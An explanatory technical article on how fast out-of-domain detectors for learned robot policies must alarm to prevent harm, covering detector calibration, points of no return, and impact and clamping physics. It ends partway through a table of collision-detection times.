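# Detection time and time to harm when learned robot policies fail

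## Learned robot policies, their detectors and the timing condition

A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction into robot motions. Engineers mostly train these networks by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the network learns to produce similar motions from similar images. The largest ones, vision-language-action models (VLAs), start from a model that already handles images and text, so one network can attempt many tasks when instructed. VLAs still fail, often for reasons nobody anticipated. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) list changed lighting, new textures and rare combinations of objects among the triggers, and warn that failures can damage equipment or endanger people.

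A common safeguard is an out-of-domain detector ("detector" for short), a second program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the situation or the robot's behaviour differs too much from what the policy learned. After an alarm, the robot still needs time to brake, back away or tighten its grip, so the alarm can prevent harm only if the robot responds before the harm occurs.

### How a policy drives an arm

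A robot arm controlled by a learned policy has several processes running at different rates. Cameras supply roughly 10 to 60 images per second. A policy call, meaning one pass of the latest images through the network, is slower. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) puts a typical call to a vision-language-action (VLA) model at 50 to 300 milliseconds (ms). The time depends heavily on the computer. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026) timed four models at 117 to 396 ms on a powerful desktop graphics card and at 304 to 2,603 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to mount on the robot.

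At 50 targets per second, a control step lasts 20 ms, but π0, a widely used VLA, needs 76 ms to generate its actions on the same desktop card, according to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026). The arm cannot wait that long for each new target, so the policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions that the arm carries out in order. Chunks hold 8 to 16 actions in the models that Jung and colleagues tested, while Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, describes chunks of 50 actions that cover one second.

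Most policies output target positions. A low-level controller compares each target with the measured position and sets the motor torque, up to 1,000 times a second. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* gives that rate for both the commands sent to its research arm and the joint measurements it returns. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) describes a slower system in which the policy produces 25 actions per second, software splits each 40 ms action into five equal steps, and a UR3 industrial arm follows them at 125 steps per second. The arm finishes the whole chunk of actions before the next policy call.

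While a chunk of actions plays out, no new image influences the motion. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a simulated test of how well policies tolerate changes in hardware, the arm takes up a new action every 50 ms, but the network runs only once every eight actions, or every 400 ms. If something goes wrong between runs, only the low-level controller responds, and it cannot tell an intended contact from an obstacle. As Zhang and Deng explain, it pushes harder as the position error grows, until something yields or a limit trips.

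Many systems start the next policy call while the current chunk is still running. This removes the pauses between chunks, but the arm then acts on older images.

### What a detector adds

A detector computes a score *s* at every step, usually a single number that rises as the situation looks worse. It raises an alarm at the first time *t* when *s* ≥ *h*, where *h* is a threshold. The alarm should trigger a fallback, a prepared action that replaces the policy.

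The score can come from several places:

- Novel observations. The detector measures how far the current images lie from those of successful runs; FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced, learns scores of this kind without any examples of failure.
- Uncertain or inconsistent actions. The detector samples several chunks and measures their spread, or checks whether each new chunk agrees with the previous one where the two overlap in time, as in one half of the Sentinel system that Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes.
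- The policy's internal activations. A small extra network reads the numbers inside the VLA and estimates how likely the run is to fail; *SAFE* (2025) trains one on both successful and failed runs.
- An outside vision-language model. It receives video of the run and a description of the task, and answers whether the robot is still on course.

Some detectors mix these. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) computes two scores and alarms if either one crosses its own threshold.

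Detectors that treat novelty as failure raise false alarms when a policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. Agia tested a simulated task in which two robots close a box, then changed the size of the box. The policy still succeeded in 41% of those runs, but three detectors that scored only how unfamiliar the images were raised an alarm in every successful run.

The fallback needs as much thought as the detector's score. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that stopping a robot by cutting its power may release its load or destabilise the machine, so the right fallback depends on what the robot is doing at that moment.

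### Error rates and what calibration promises

Two rates describe a detector at a fixed threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of failed runs in which it alarms. The false-alarm rate (papers usually write "false-positive rate") is the share of successful runs in which it alarms. Lowering the threshold is the obvious way to gain time, because it can make alarms earlier but never later. It also raises the false-alarm rate.

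Even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector then raises 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated the false-alarm rate a simulated robot could tolerate if every alarm meant stopping and starting over. Even with a detector that recognised every failing run at once, the limit was only 2.0 to 3.3%, above which needless restarts outweighed the savings from stopping early. Their calculation counts time and resets, not injuries, and the tolerable rate is presumably higher where a missed failure can break a hand. But operators tend to switch off an alarm that keeps interrupting successful runs.

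Researchers use AUROC to compare detectors without picking a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *FailureSpot* (2026) computes AUROC both for whole runs and for single time steps, and the two versions measure different things.

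A deployed robot needs an alarm threshold, which is usually chosen by conformal prediction. This method takes the highest score from each of a set of successful calibration runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs, say 5%, would have crossed it. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs (exchangeability), the chance of a false alarm at any point in it is at most about 5%. *SAFE* varies the threshold over the course of a run, while *VLA-FAIL* keeps it constant because its real-world runs differ too much in length.

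With only ten calibration runs, a new successful run has one chance in eleven of scoring above all of them, so even a threshold set at the highest calibration score allows about 9% false alarms. The exact method includes a correction for small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits it and so treats its stated error level as approximate.

The guarantee also covers only successful runs, the only kind in the calibration data, so it gives no assurance that the detector will catch a failure. Agia acknowledges this about Sentinel and notes that guaranteeing detection would require failed runs too. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, which is when an out-of-domain detector is needed. Podolinsky and colleagues checked this in 14 experiments on a simulated benchmark. A standard conformal threshold kept false alarms within the target in 57 to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks,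 and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. Some misses on familiar tasks can be expected, since the guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets and any single set can be unrepresentative, but the result on unfamiliar tasks shows that the guarantee broke down.

Their own method also calibrates on failed runs, and bounds missed failures and false alarms together. When no threshold can meet both targets, it returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of the experiments where the method did return a threshold, which is a large improvement but still far from a guarantee.

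### The timing condition

None of these numbers involves a deadline. The condition for an alarm to prevent harm does:

detection delay + reaction time + stopping time < time to harm

Failure onset is the moment the mistake or disturbance begins. Detection delay runs from onset to the alarm, and it is negative if the alarm comes first. Reaction time runs from the alarm until the robot begins to brake or change course. It can be long if the alarm has to wait for the current chunk to finish, and short if the alarm goes straight to the low-level controller. Stopping time runs from the start of braking to standstill. If the fallback is something other than stopping, the time until it takes effect replaces stopping time. Time to harm runs from onset until injury or damage would occur if nothing intervened.

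Car makers already follow a rule of this form. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) summarises the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 as requiring that the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state be less than the "fault tolerant time interval", the time between the fault and the hazardous event. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) proposes two similar intervals for robots. The first runs from the onset of the hazard to the first usable alert, and the second from that alert until a stop, fallback or human takeover takes effect.

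For example, a robot arm might be carrying a glass whose base is 20 cm above a table. The fingers hold the glass near the rim, so it will fall if it slides 3 cm. At time zero it begins to slip.

If the glass is wet and friction nearly vanishes, the glass falls almost freely, leaving the fingers after about 80 ms and hitting the table after about 200 ms. If it instead slides at a steady 18 mm per second, it leaves the fingers after 1.7 seconds and hits the table about 0.2 seconds later. Real slips are probably somewhere between the two.

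Touch sensors in the fingertips can also detect slips. *SlipSense* (2026) detected over 90% of slips at 18 mm per second within 21 ms, although some slower slips took over 0.4 seconds (more than 100 sensor frames). *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) reports a detection delay of about 20 ms and another 10 ms to compute the new grip. After 30 ms, even the wet glass has dropped less than half a centimetre, and the fingers have about 50 ms left to squeeze. (The human reflex starts to raise grip force about 74 ms after a slip, so a person might well drop this glass.) On the actual robot, however, the sensor data travelled in blocks, which increased the total delay to between 100 and 400 ms, too long to save the wet glass but easily short enough for the creeping glass.

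A detector that reads the policy's activations gets new information only when the policy runs. Podolinsky and colleagues report that their simulated robot calls the policy every 400 ms, and that each call takes 54 ms to compute and the detector well under 1 ms. If the slip starts just after an image is taken, the alarm comes about 450 ms later at the earliest. By then the wet glass has been on the table for a quarter of a second. If 7 mm of sliding in the image is enough to move the score, the alarm comes more than a second before the creeping glass leaves the fingers. An outside vision-language model would be too slow for both glasses. Agia measured a mean response time of 14 seconds from GPT-4o, and while newer models may answer faster, the wet glass hits the table a fifth of a second after the slip starts.

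Whether detection comes in time also depends on the fallback. When a glass is slipping, halting the arm doesn't help, and a firmer grip works only until the glass leaves the fingers. The point of no return for tightening the grip, meaning the last moment at which it can still work, therefore comes well before impact.

### Accurate and too late

If the activation-based detector alarmed 450 ms into every slip of a wet glass and at no other time, it would have a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-alarm rate of zero and an AUROC of 1, but every alarm would come too late to save the glass.

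Published accuracy scores can include alarms that come too late to prevent harm. Agia counts a detection as correct if the alarm comes at any step of a failed run. On the box-closing task, the best version of the consistency detector reached 96% accuracy, with mean alarm times of 7.2 seconds in familiar conditions and 14.7 seconds with altered boxes. Those times are measured from the start of the run, not the onset of the failure, so they do not show whether the alarm came before the damage. The experiment was meant to detect failures as they occur, not predict them, so this is not a flaw, but the 96% cannot be read as the rate at which the detector would prevent harm.

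Podolinsky and colleagues tighten the measure by counting an alarm only if it comes at or before the labelled failure time, when the mistake becomes obvious or a human would step in. This excludes the worst cases, but the deadline for preventing harm can fall before or after that time. The rule rejects an alarm half a second into the slow slip, even though it would have saved the glass. It also counts an alarm raised just as a fast arm swings toward someone's wrist, even if the arm would hit the wrist before it could brake. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends that researchers report the hazard's deadline and any harm done before the alarm alongside the detection scores.

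## Failure onset, the point of no return and harm

Suppose a robot is carrying a full mug to a shelf, and its fingers have closed on the mug slightly off-centre. The bad grip is the failure onset, though nothing looks wrong yet. The failure becomes visible two seconds later, when the mug starts to tilt. The task is lost soon after, when the tilt is so bad that the policy, left alone, will almost never finish the job. For perhaps another half second, a gentle stop would still keep the mug in the fingers. After that, the mug falls whatever the arm does, so the point of no return for a stop has passed. Harm occurs when the mug hits the floor or someone's foot.

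Papers often merge several of these moments into one "failure time". Their order also varies, since a policy can make its task impossible to complete before anything looks wrong, and it can injure someone during a run that ends in success.

### Three working definitions of failure time

The annotators for *SAFE* marked when they would have taken over from the robot. If the robot got stuck, they waited until a few seconds had passed or the policy had retried the grasp a few times. If a run looked plausible but ran out of time, they marked its end. Podolinsky and colleagues label the first obvious mistake and use the takeover rule only when no single mistake stands out. Both definitions mark visible failure, so an alarm that comes a second before the label may still come long after the bad grip that caused it.

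Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, use the simulator's records instead. They date failure to the first wrong-object, drop or stall event, or to the end of the run if none occurs. The failure time therefore doesn't depend on how long an annotator waits before judging that a run has failed, but the triggers also have delays. A stall, for example, registers only after 25 steps with almost no progress. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that a timeout may come well after recovery became impossible. They also discard events from runs that later succeed, so a robot that drops a bowl, picks it up and finishes the task has no recorded failure.

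Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measure loss of the task directly. They restore saved simulator states, rerun the policy from each one, and define the point of no return as the point after which its estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. They warn that this measures what the particular policy can recover from, which may be much less than what is physically possible. A state late in the run can also look hopeless just because there is no time left to finish.

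The onset is even harder to locate. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks it as an interval, from the earliest frame at which the failure may have begun to the frame by which it certainly has. The target length is 10 to 40 frames, or 0.5 to 2 seconds at 20 frames per second. One person marked every interval, so nobody knows how much two annotators would disagree. Uncertainty about the onset hardly matters for a stalled robot, but when a glass falls 20 cm in 200 ms, the interval is several times longer than the whole accident, and a detection delay measured from it would be meaningless.

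### Task failure and harm

All three definitions are based on what the robot was instructed to do. Harm is a separate matter, and its legal and technical definitions differ. The EU's Machinery Directive defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. KANBrief (2015) explains that damage to health includes mental effects. Under the directive, a broken glass is a hazard only if it may hurt someone. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, also counts damage to property and the environment as harm.

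Many task failures cause no harm. In the four sets of runs that Podolinsky and colleagues labelled, the robot got stuck in 12 to 30% of failures and knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object in 9 to 18%.

A robot can complete its task and still have a physical incident, such as a drop, along the way. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded such incidents separately from task completion. On one set of simulated tasks, the original policy completed every run, but 30.6% of the runs included an incident. If a detector were trained on task outcomes alone, its training data would label all of those runs as normal.

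The same experiments show that preventing a task doesn't make the robot safe. Liu and colleagues took policies trained to avoid a forbidden task and gave them control partway through it. One of these policies finished the forbidden task in only 12.2% of runs, averaged over three sets of tasks, but had incidents in 16.3%. Some policies left a bottle-placing task unfinished by dropping the bottle. A policy trained to hold still had no recorded incidents, while one trained to return to its home position had them in 4.1% of runs. The incidents were simulated, so they are weak evidence of how often anything would break, but they show that a detector's target and its fallback both need a definition of harm separate from task failure.

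### Stricter definitions from control and safety engineering

Control engineers have a much stronger notion of "too late", which Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced in the early 2000s in *Inevitable collision states*. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if every trajectory it could follow from there eventually hits an obstacle. The definition accounts for the dynamics of the robot and any moving obstacles.

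*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, treats the same idea as a set of states. A starting state *x*(0) belongs to the region if, for every control input, *x*(*t*) lies inside an obstacle at some later time *t*. For a robot that can stop instantly, the region is just the obstacles. Momentum enlarges the region because braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which grows with the square of the speed. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 10 cm to stop and one moving at 2 m/s needs 40 cm.

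LaValle also describes a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot back out. It can avoid a collision by stopping, so it is technically outside the region of inevitable collision, and it fails its task without causing harm.

In an inevitable collision state, every possible motion leads to a collision, whereas the test by Rogers and colleagues considers only what one policy tends to do. A robot can therefore fail its task long before a collision becomes inevitable. The set of inevitable collision states is also hard to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too conservative or fail to guarantee safety. Manipulation adds a difficulty because an arm has to touch things to do its job, so "collision" is too broad a word for what it should avoid.

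Backward reachable sets avoid that last problem by letting the engineer choose the bad outcome. Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin gave the standard formulation for systems with an adversary in 2005. The engineer picks a set *F* of states to avoid, such as "glass on the floor" or "contact force above the limit", and a time horizon *T*. The backward reachable set (strictly a "tube", since it covers all times up to *T*) contains every state from which the worst possible disturbance can drive the system into *F* within *T*, however the controller responds. If the only response allowed is full braking, the edge of this set is the point of no return for a stop. The calculation needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, which is usually missing when a learned policy handles a slippery mug.

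Safety standards define time intervals instead of sets. In IEC 61508, process safety time starts when a failure that could lead to a hazardous event occurs in the equipment or its control system. It ends when protective action must be complete to prevent that event. In the car standard ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval is, strictly, the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

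Process safety time and the fault-tolerant interval can end at different moments. In the mug example, a stop has to be complete before the mug slips out of the fingers, but the mug hits the floor later. If the impact is the hazardous event, process safety time for a stop ends when the mug slips, and the fault-tolerant interval ends when it hits the floor. The word "minimum" in the car standard means that a designer should plan for the fastest credible accident, since an average over recorded failures would allow too much time.

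Neither definition fits a learned policy perfectly. Both measure time from a fault or failure in the equipment, but a policy can command a dangerous motion while every component works as built. In that case, time has to be measured from failure onset instead, whose timing is uncertain.

### Stop, retreat or takeover

The last moment at which an alarm is useful depends on what the robot does after it. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, measured this moment for an emergency stop. Their robot arm carried a box on a flat plate at full speed, and only friction held the box in place. They labelled *t*_fail, when the box fell, and *t*_stop, the last time step at which an emergency stop still prevented the fall. To find *t*_stop, they replayed the same motion and stopped it at different times, halving the search interval until a stop at one step saved the box and a stop at the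 next did not. They did this in simulation and on a physical robot.

This is the most direct measurement of a point of no return for a stop in the recent work on failure prediction. It also accounts for the possibility that a late stop may itself throw the box off, because braking changes the forces on it. Subtracting the stopping time from the time to harm would miss this effect. The halving search assumes that stops work up to some moment and fail from then on, which need not be true if the arm passes through a sharp turn and then a gentle stretch.

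Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved states from 66 failed simulated runs and compared letting the policy continue with a scripted retreat. The retreat froze the arm, put down anything it was holding, backed away and then returned control to the policy. Continuing had at least a roughly even chance of success from some moment in only 14 of the failures, while the retreat did in 33. In the 13 failures where both responses had such a moment, the last one came a median of 40 steps later with the retreat, or about two seconds at 20 steps per second.

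Retreating doesn't always help. For a deliberately weakened policy, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. In 8 of 20 failures examined more closely, the chance of success after a retreat rose and fell over time, so an intervention that fails at one moment may work a second later.

A simpler version moves the arm back towards an earlier position and lets the policy retry. This cut failure rates by 19 to 48% on a set of long simulated tasks in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026). It is presumably most useful when the arm's own position is the problem, since moving the arm back does not undo changes to objects, such as a spilled drink.

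A person can rescue far more failing runs than the policy can. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a human operator took over at random frames within the onset interval and finished the task in 86 to 90% of attempts at the three easier difficulty levels. The original policy, restarted from the midpoints of other failures at the same levels, succeeded in 23%. Both had 90 seconds of simulated time. If the point of no return is defined by what the policy can recover from, most of the runs the operator took over had probably already passed it, even though the operator could still finish the task.

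But that operator started from a paused simulation with the controls ready. In a real room, a person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and take the controls while the robot keeps moving. If the arm is about to hit someone, a takeover is probably the first option to become too late and an automatic stop the last. The order reverses if the aim is to finish the task, because a stop can't do that.

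Even an automatic repair takes time to prepare. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats actions as irreversible if the arm will carry them out while a new chunk is being computed, and replaces only the later ones. For any intervention, the latest useful time for an alarm is therefore the point of no return minus the reaction time. When standing still is safe, the point of no return for a stop is the time of harm minus the stopping time, which gives the timing condition from the previous section.

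### Five hard cases

The table applies the three working definitions to five cases. The entries are judgements about typical versions of each accident.

| Case | A person would take over | First logged event | Policy can no longer succeed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stalls in front of a drawer | A few seconds into the stall | After 25 steps without progress | Possibly only when time runs out | None |
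| Robot delivers a box but hits a bystander on the way | No label, since the run succeeds | None, since the run succeeds | Never | At contact |
| Screw enters at a slant and cross-threads | When it visibly tilts or jams | When it stops advancing | When the thread is ruined, or earlier | As torque deforms the thread |
| Glass slips and falls | When it visibly slips | After it has left the fingers | When it leaves the fingers | At impact |
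| Arm presses a hand against a table | When someone notices, if the run fails | A stall, if the arm stops advancing | Perhaps never | From contact, worsening as force builds |

For the stalled robot, the definitions can disagree by many seconds without affecting safety, because the robot has already stopped and a stop command would change nothing. In the bystander case, however, none of the three definitions covers the accident, so a detector could score perfectly on all of them without ever raising an alarm about it.

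Harm can precede visible failure. In the screw example, the thread may be damaged before the screw looks crooked on camera. Early on, the robot can stop, reverse the screw and start again. Once torque has deformed the thread, reversing may free the screw but won't repair the hole. Pulling the tool straight back while the screw is engaged could cause more damage.

In the glass example, the task is lost at nearly the same time as the point of no return for a firmer grip. A simulator can hide this if the simulated glass survives the fall. The policy may then pick it up and finish the task, so the restart test would put the point of no return much later or find none.

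Stopping needs the most care in the case of the hand. If the arm freezes with its target position still below the hand, the controller keeps pressing down. Locked brakes can also keep the hand pinned. A stop prevents the injury only if it comes before the force gets too high. After that, backing away can still release the hand and limit the damage. The safest response may be to stop and then back away, if the free direction is known.

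### Do long failures build up slowly?

Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, argues that a robot policy "rarely fails all at once". In Chen's account, a mistimed grasp puts the arm in a slightly unfamiliar position, the next action makes the error worse, and this continues until the robot cannot recover. If so, detectors have plenty of time to catch the failure before that point. However, Chen illustrates this process with a schematic, and the tests are in simulation.

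The theoretical support for the idea that failures are gradual is a classical result about imitation learning, but the result does not show this. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step while still on the demonstrated path, and that after its first mistake every remaining step may go wrong. Over *T* steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most about *εT*²/2. With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 200, that is 20 bad steps, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step. This explains why long tasks are hard for imitation, but the bound is the same whether the first mistake leads to a slow drift or ruins the task at once.

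Chen also trained a small network on the policy's activations, and it could partly separate failing from successful runs using only the first 30% of their steps (AUROC 0.76). Either gradual deterioration or a difficult starting position would produce this result. Some runs seem hopeless from the beginning. In 52 of the 66 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined, the policy's chance of success was below 50% at every saved moment.

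The other 14 failures offer better evidence for a slow build-up. In the runs where the robot later dropped an object, the last moment at which the policy could probably still succeed came a median of 34 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, before the drop. The sample is tiny, though, and a detector may not be able to tell when the policy can no longer succeed.

The claim is most convincing for stalls, repeated missed grasps, reaching for the wrong object and grips that loosen gradually. It is weak for a wet glass that suddenly slips or a person who reaches into the arm's path, because there may be no earlier mistake to detect. The mug is an intermediate case. The bad grip lasts for seconds but the fall takes a fraction of a second, so an alarm has to come while the robot is still holding the mug.

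Simulated benchmarks probably make failures look slower than they are. Every failed run in the experiments by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues and by Rogers and colleagues ended in a timeout. The simulator let the policy keep trying after a drop or a collision, even though a glass dropped in a real kitchen would already have broken.

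## Impacts, slips and drops: how fast contact does harm

Once a robot touches something it shouldn't, or starts to lose what it is holding, the time to harm depends on masses, speeds and stiffness, so engineers can measure or estimate it without knowing anything about the policy. It ranges from a few milliseconds when a rigid arm hits a head to several seconds when an object slowly slips out of a grip. The times in this section start at first contact or first sliding, although the policy's mistake may have come earlier.

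### Blows to the head

Much of the evidence on impacts comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes tests in which a 14 kg research arm hit a car crash-test dummy at 0.2 to 2 m/s. When the arm hit the dummy's head at 2 m/s, the force peak lasted 6 to 10 ms. *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) gives a duration of about 4 to 10 ms for hard head impacts.

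The torque sensors in the arm's joints registered the blow too late because the shock first had to pass through the arm's links and slightly elastic gears. The force on the head had practically ended before the joint torque began to rise. The team then tried a nearly ideal detector, an accelerometer at the point of impact, with a controller that could change its behaviour within 1 ms, but the injury measures were no better than when the robot did not react.

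By a rough estimate, the motors would be several times too weak to stop the arm in 8 ms, even if contact were detected instantly. The arm's effective mass at the point of contact was about 4 kg, so at 2 m/s its momentum was 8 kg·m/s. Removing that in 8 ms takes an average force of 1,000 N, but an arm rated to lift 14 kg can push with about 140 N.

Not every such blow is dangerous. In the dummy tests, all the injury measures were in the lowest quarter of the best band of the European car-safety rating, and a volunteer took head impacts at up to 1.5 m/s without injury. But car-safety measures are designed to detect severe injuries. In the group's simulations, which deliberately assumed the stiffest bones in the literature, a heavy robot could break facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s. The results also assume a blunt surface and a head that is free to move. The remedies that work for a hard impact,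 such as a lower speed or a soft covering, are in place before contact.

### Why driving slower doesn't buy time

A simple model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. If *m*_R is the robot's effective mass, *m*_H the mass of the body part and *k* the stiffness of the contact, then

*μ* = *m*_R *m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H)

contact time = π√(*μ*/*k*)

peak force = *v*√(*μk*)

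where *v* is the speed of approach. The force peaks halfway through the contact. Speed appears in the formula for force but not in the one for time, so halving the speed halves the peak force without giving a detector any longer to react.

*ISO/TS 15066* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) lists the values that the technical specification of that name uses for different body parts. A hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, and a back has a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 35 N/mm. With a 4 kg robot, the formula gives a contact time of 8 ms for a hand that is free to recoil and 32 ms for a back. The force peaks halfway through, at 4 ms and 16 ms. These times are estimates, because real tissue gets stiffer as it compresses, but they show how quickly the force peaks even on soft parts of the body.

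Padding lowers *k*, which reduces the force and lengthens the contact. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot with a soft sensor skin struck a slightly deformable bucket, and video of the collision suggested a contact time of around 20 to 30 ms.

### Softer body parts

In the 2008 tests, Haddadin and colleagues also ran the arm into people who stood relaxed and could not see it coming. At 0.7 m/s against the chest, the detector raised an alarm after about 14 ms, and the contact force fell to zero within 100 ms. The force never exceeded about 75 N, but it passed 150 N when the arm did not react. The chest is soft and the trunk is heavy, so contact lasts long enough for the arm's reaction to reduce the peak force.

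With an outstretched arm at 1.5 m/s, the reaction could not soften the first short peak, but it removed the push that followed. The team found the same pattern on a test rig with a spring-loaded sled in place of a human arm. At 0.4 m/s, the first peak passed in under 25 ms, and none of the four reactions they tried reduced it.

The reactions did differ in what happened next. Stopping or actively moving away from the force ended the first contact quickly, but the sled then sprang back and hit the robot again. Letting the arm go limp avoided an abrupt rebound but took up to 400 ms to bring the force to zero. The paper recommends moving away first and then going limp.

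A long impact gives a detector plenty of time but can still cause serious harm. In *The "DLR Crash Report"*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues tested a 2,350 kg industrial robot on a dummy and found that chest impacts lasted over 150 ms, compared with about 5 ms for head impacts. At 4.1 m/s, the robot compressed the dummy's chest to a potentially lethal depth, even though nothing held the dummy in place. A warning after 14 ms would help only if such a heavy machine could lose most of its speed in the remaining time.

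### Clamping and the half-second boundary

Impacts are more dangerous when the body part cannot move away. According to Haddadin and colleagues, a report by the United Auto Workers, a US union, indicates that most of the robot-related injuries it recorded involved clamping.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it can be trapped between the robot and something else. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021), a test procedure from the EU robot safety project COVR, adds a time limit, treating the first 500 ms of a measured force curve as transient and the rest as quasi-static. Its example is a worker who reaches in to straighten a slipped part and gets a hand trapped.

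These two distinctions can conflict. Suppose a robot pins a hand against a table, detects the contact and backs off after 200 ms. The contact is quasi-static because the hand could not recoil, but transient because it was short. Kirschner and colleagues quote an Austrian guide that treats any contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can then withdraw. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) counts a blow to a constrained body part as transient if no clamping follows, while *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) limits transient contact to cases where clamping is impossible.

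The choice affects the predicted force. The formula above uses a mass of 0.6 kg for a free hand, but a hand held against a table has an effectively infinite mass because the table keeps it from moving. For a 4 kg robot at the same speed, this makes the peak force 2.8 times as high. An engineer who classes a short clamp as transient and uses the free-hand mass would therefore allow the robot to move far too fast.

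The half-second boundary is also only a convention for reading force curves, and a trapped hand can be hurt much sooner. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* cites a limit of 140 N for sustained contact from the 2025 version of ISO 10218-2. If a stiff arm keeps moving at constant speed into a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force reaches that limit after 1.9 mm of travel, which takes about 7 ms at 250 mm/s, 37 ms at 50 mm/s and 190 ms at 10 mm/s. Driving slower therefore gives more time to react in a clamp, unlike in a free impact.

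Detection is most valuable when the robot keeps pressing, because the force would otherwise persist or keep growing. In one DLR test, Haddadin and colleagues had an arm press against a dummy's head at 0.2 m/s. After a short first peak, the force on the neck climbed steadily for several tenths of a second. It was much lower with collision detection switched on. In another of their tests, the arm pressed on a dummy's clamped chest while nearly straight, a position in which modest joint torques can produce very large forces. The force again dropped quickly after the collision alarm.

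Clamping of the hand and forearm usually determines how designers set up a shared workspace, according to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers. The guide also requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. This matters for a learned policy whose fallback is to freeze, because freezing can keep a person trapped.

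### Detecting a collision from the joints

Most arms have no touch-sensitive skin, so they infer contact from joint measurements. The usual method is a momentum observer, a small program that runs in the low-level controller and can therefore detect contact without waiting for the policy.

The observer first calculates the arm's momentum *p* from the measured joint angles and speeds. It then works out what the momentum should be, given the torques acting on the joints and a model of gravity, friction and the arm's own motion. Any difference must come from an outside force or from an error in the model. In equation form, for an arm that starts at rest,

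*r*(*t*) = *K* [ *p*(*t*) − ∫₀ᵗ (*τ* − *β* + *r*) d*s* ]

Here *r* is the estimate of the external torque, *τ* the torque that drives the joints, *β* the modelled effects of gravity, friction and motion, and *K* a gain that the engineer chooses. The estimate *r* also appears inside the integral, so it stops growing once it accounts for all of the external torque. The observer raises an alarm when *r* exceeds a threshold in any joint. It does not require the arm's acceleration, which is hard to obtain because calculating it from joint angles greatly amplifies sensor noise.

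If the model is exact, the estimate follows the true external torque *τ*_ext according to

d*r*/d*t* = *K* (*τ*_ext − *r*)

After a sudden push, *r* takes 1/*K* to cover 63% of the gap, which is 50 ms for a gain of 20 per second and 2 ms for a gain of 500 per second. A high gain shortens the delay but lets through more sensor noise and brief model errors. The threshold then has to be higher to prevent false alarms, so *r* takes longer to reach it or never does.

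Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, using a flat robot in which three motor-driven chains move a shared platform at up to 0.8 m/s. The robot ran into a fixed pylon or clamped it. For each gain, they set the threshold at twice the largest force the observer wrongly registered while the robot moved without contact. They also tested a second method that estimates acceleration from a motion sensor on the platform, then calculates the outside force directly.

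| Method | Force threshold | Platform hits pylon | Outer link hits pylon | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, gain 20 per second | 13 N | 12 ms | 34 ms | 41 ms |
| Observer, gain 100 per second | 22 N | 6 ms | 24 ms | 41 ms |
| Observer, gain 135 per second | 29 N | 6 ms | 25 ms | 47 ms |
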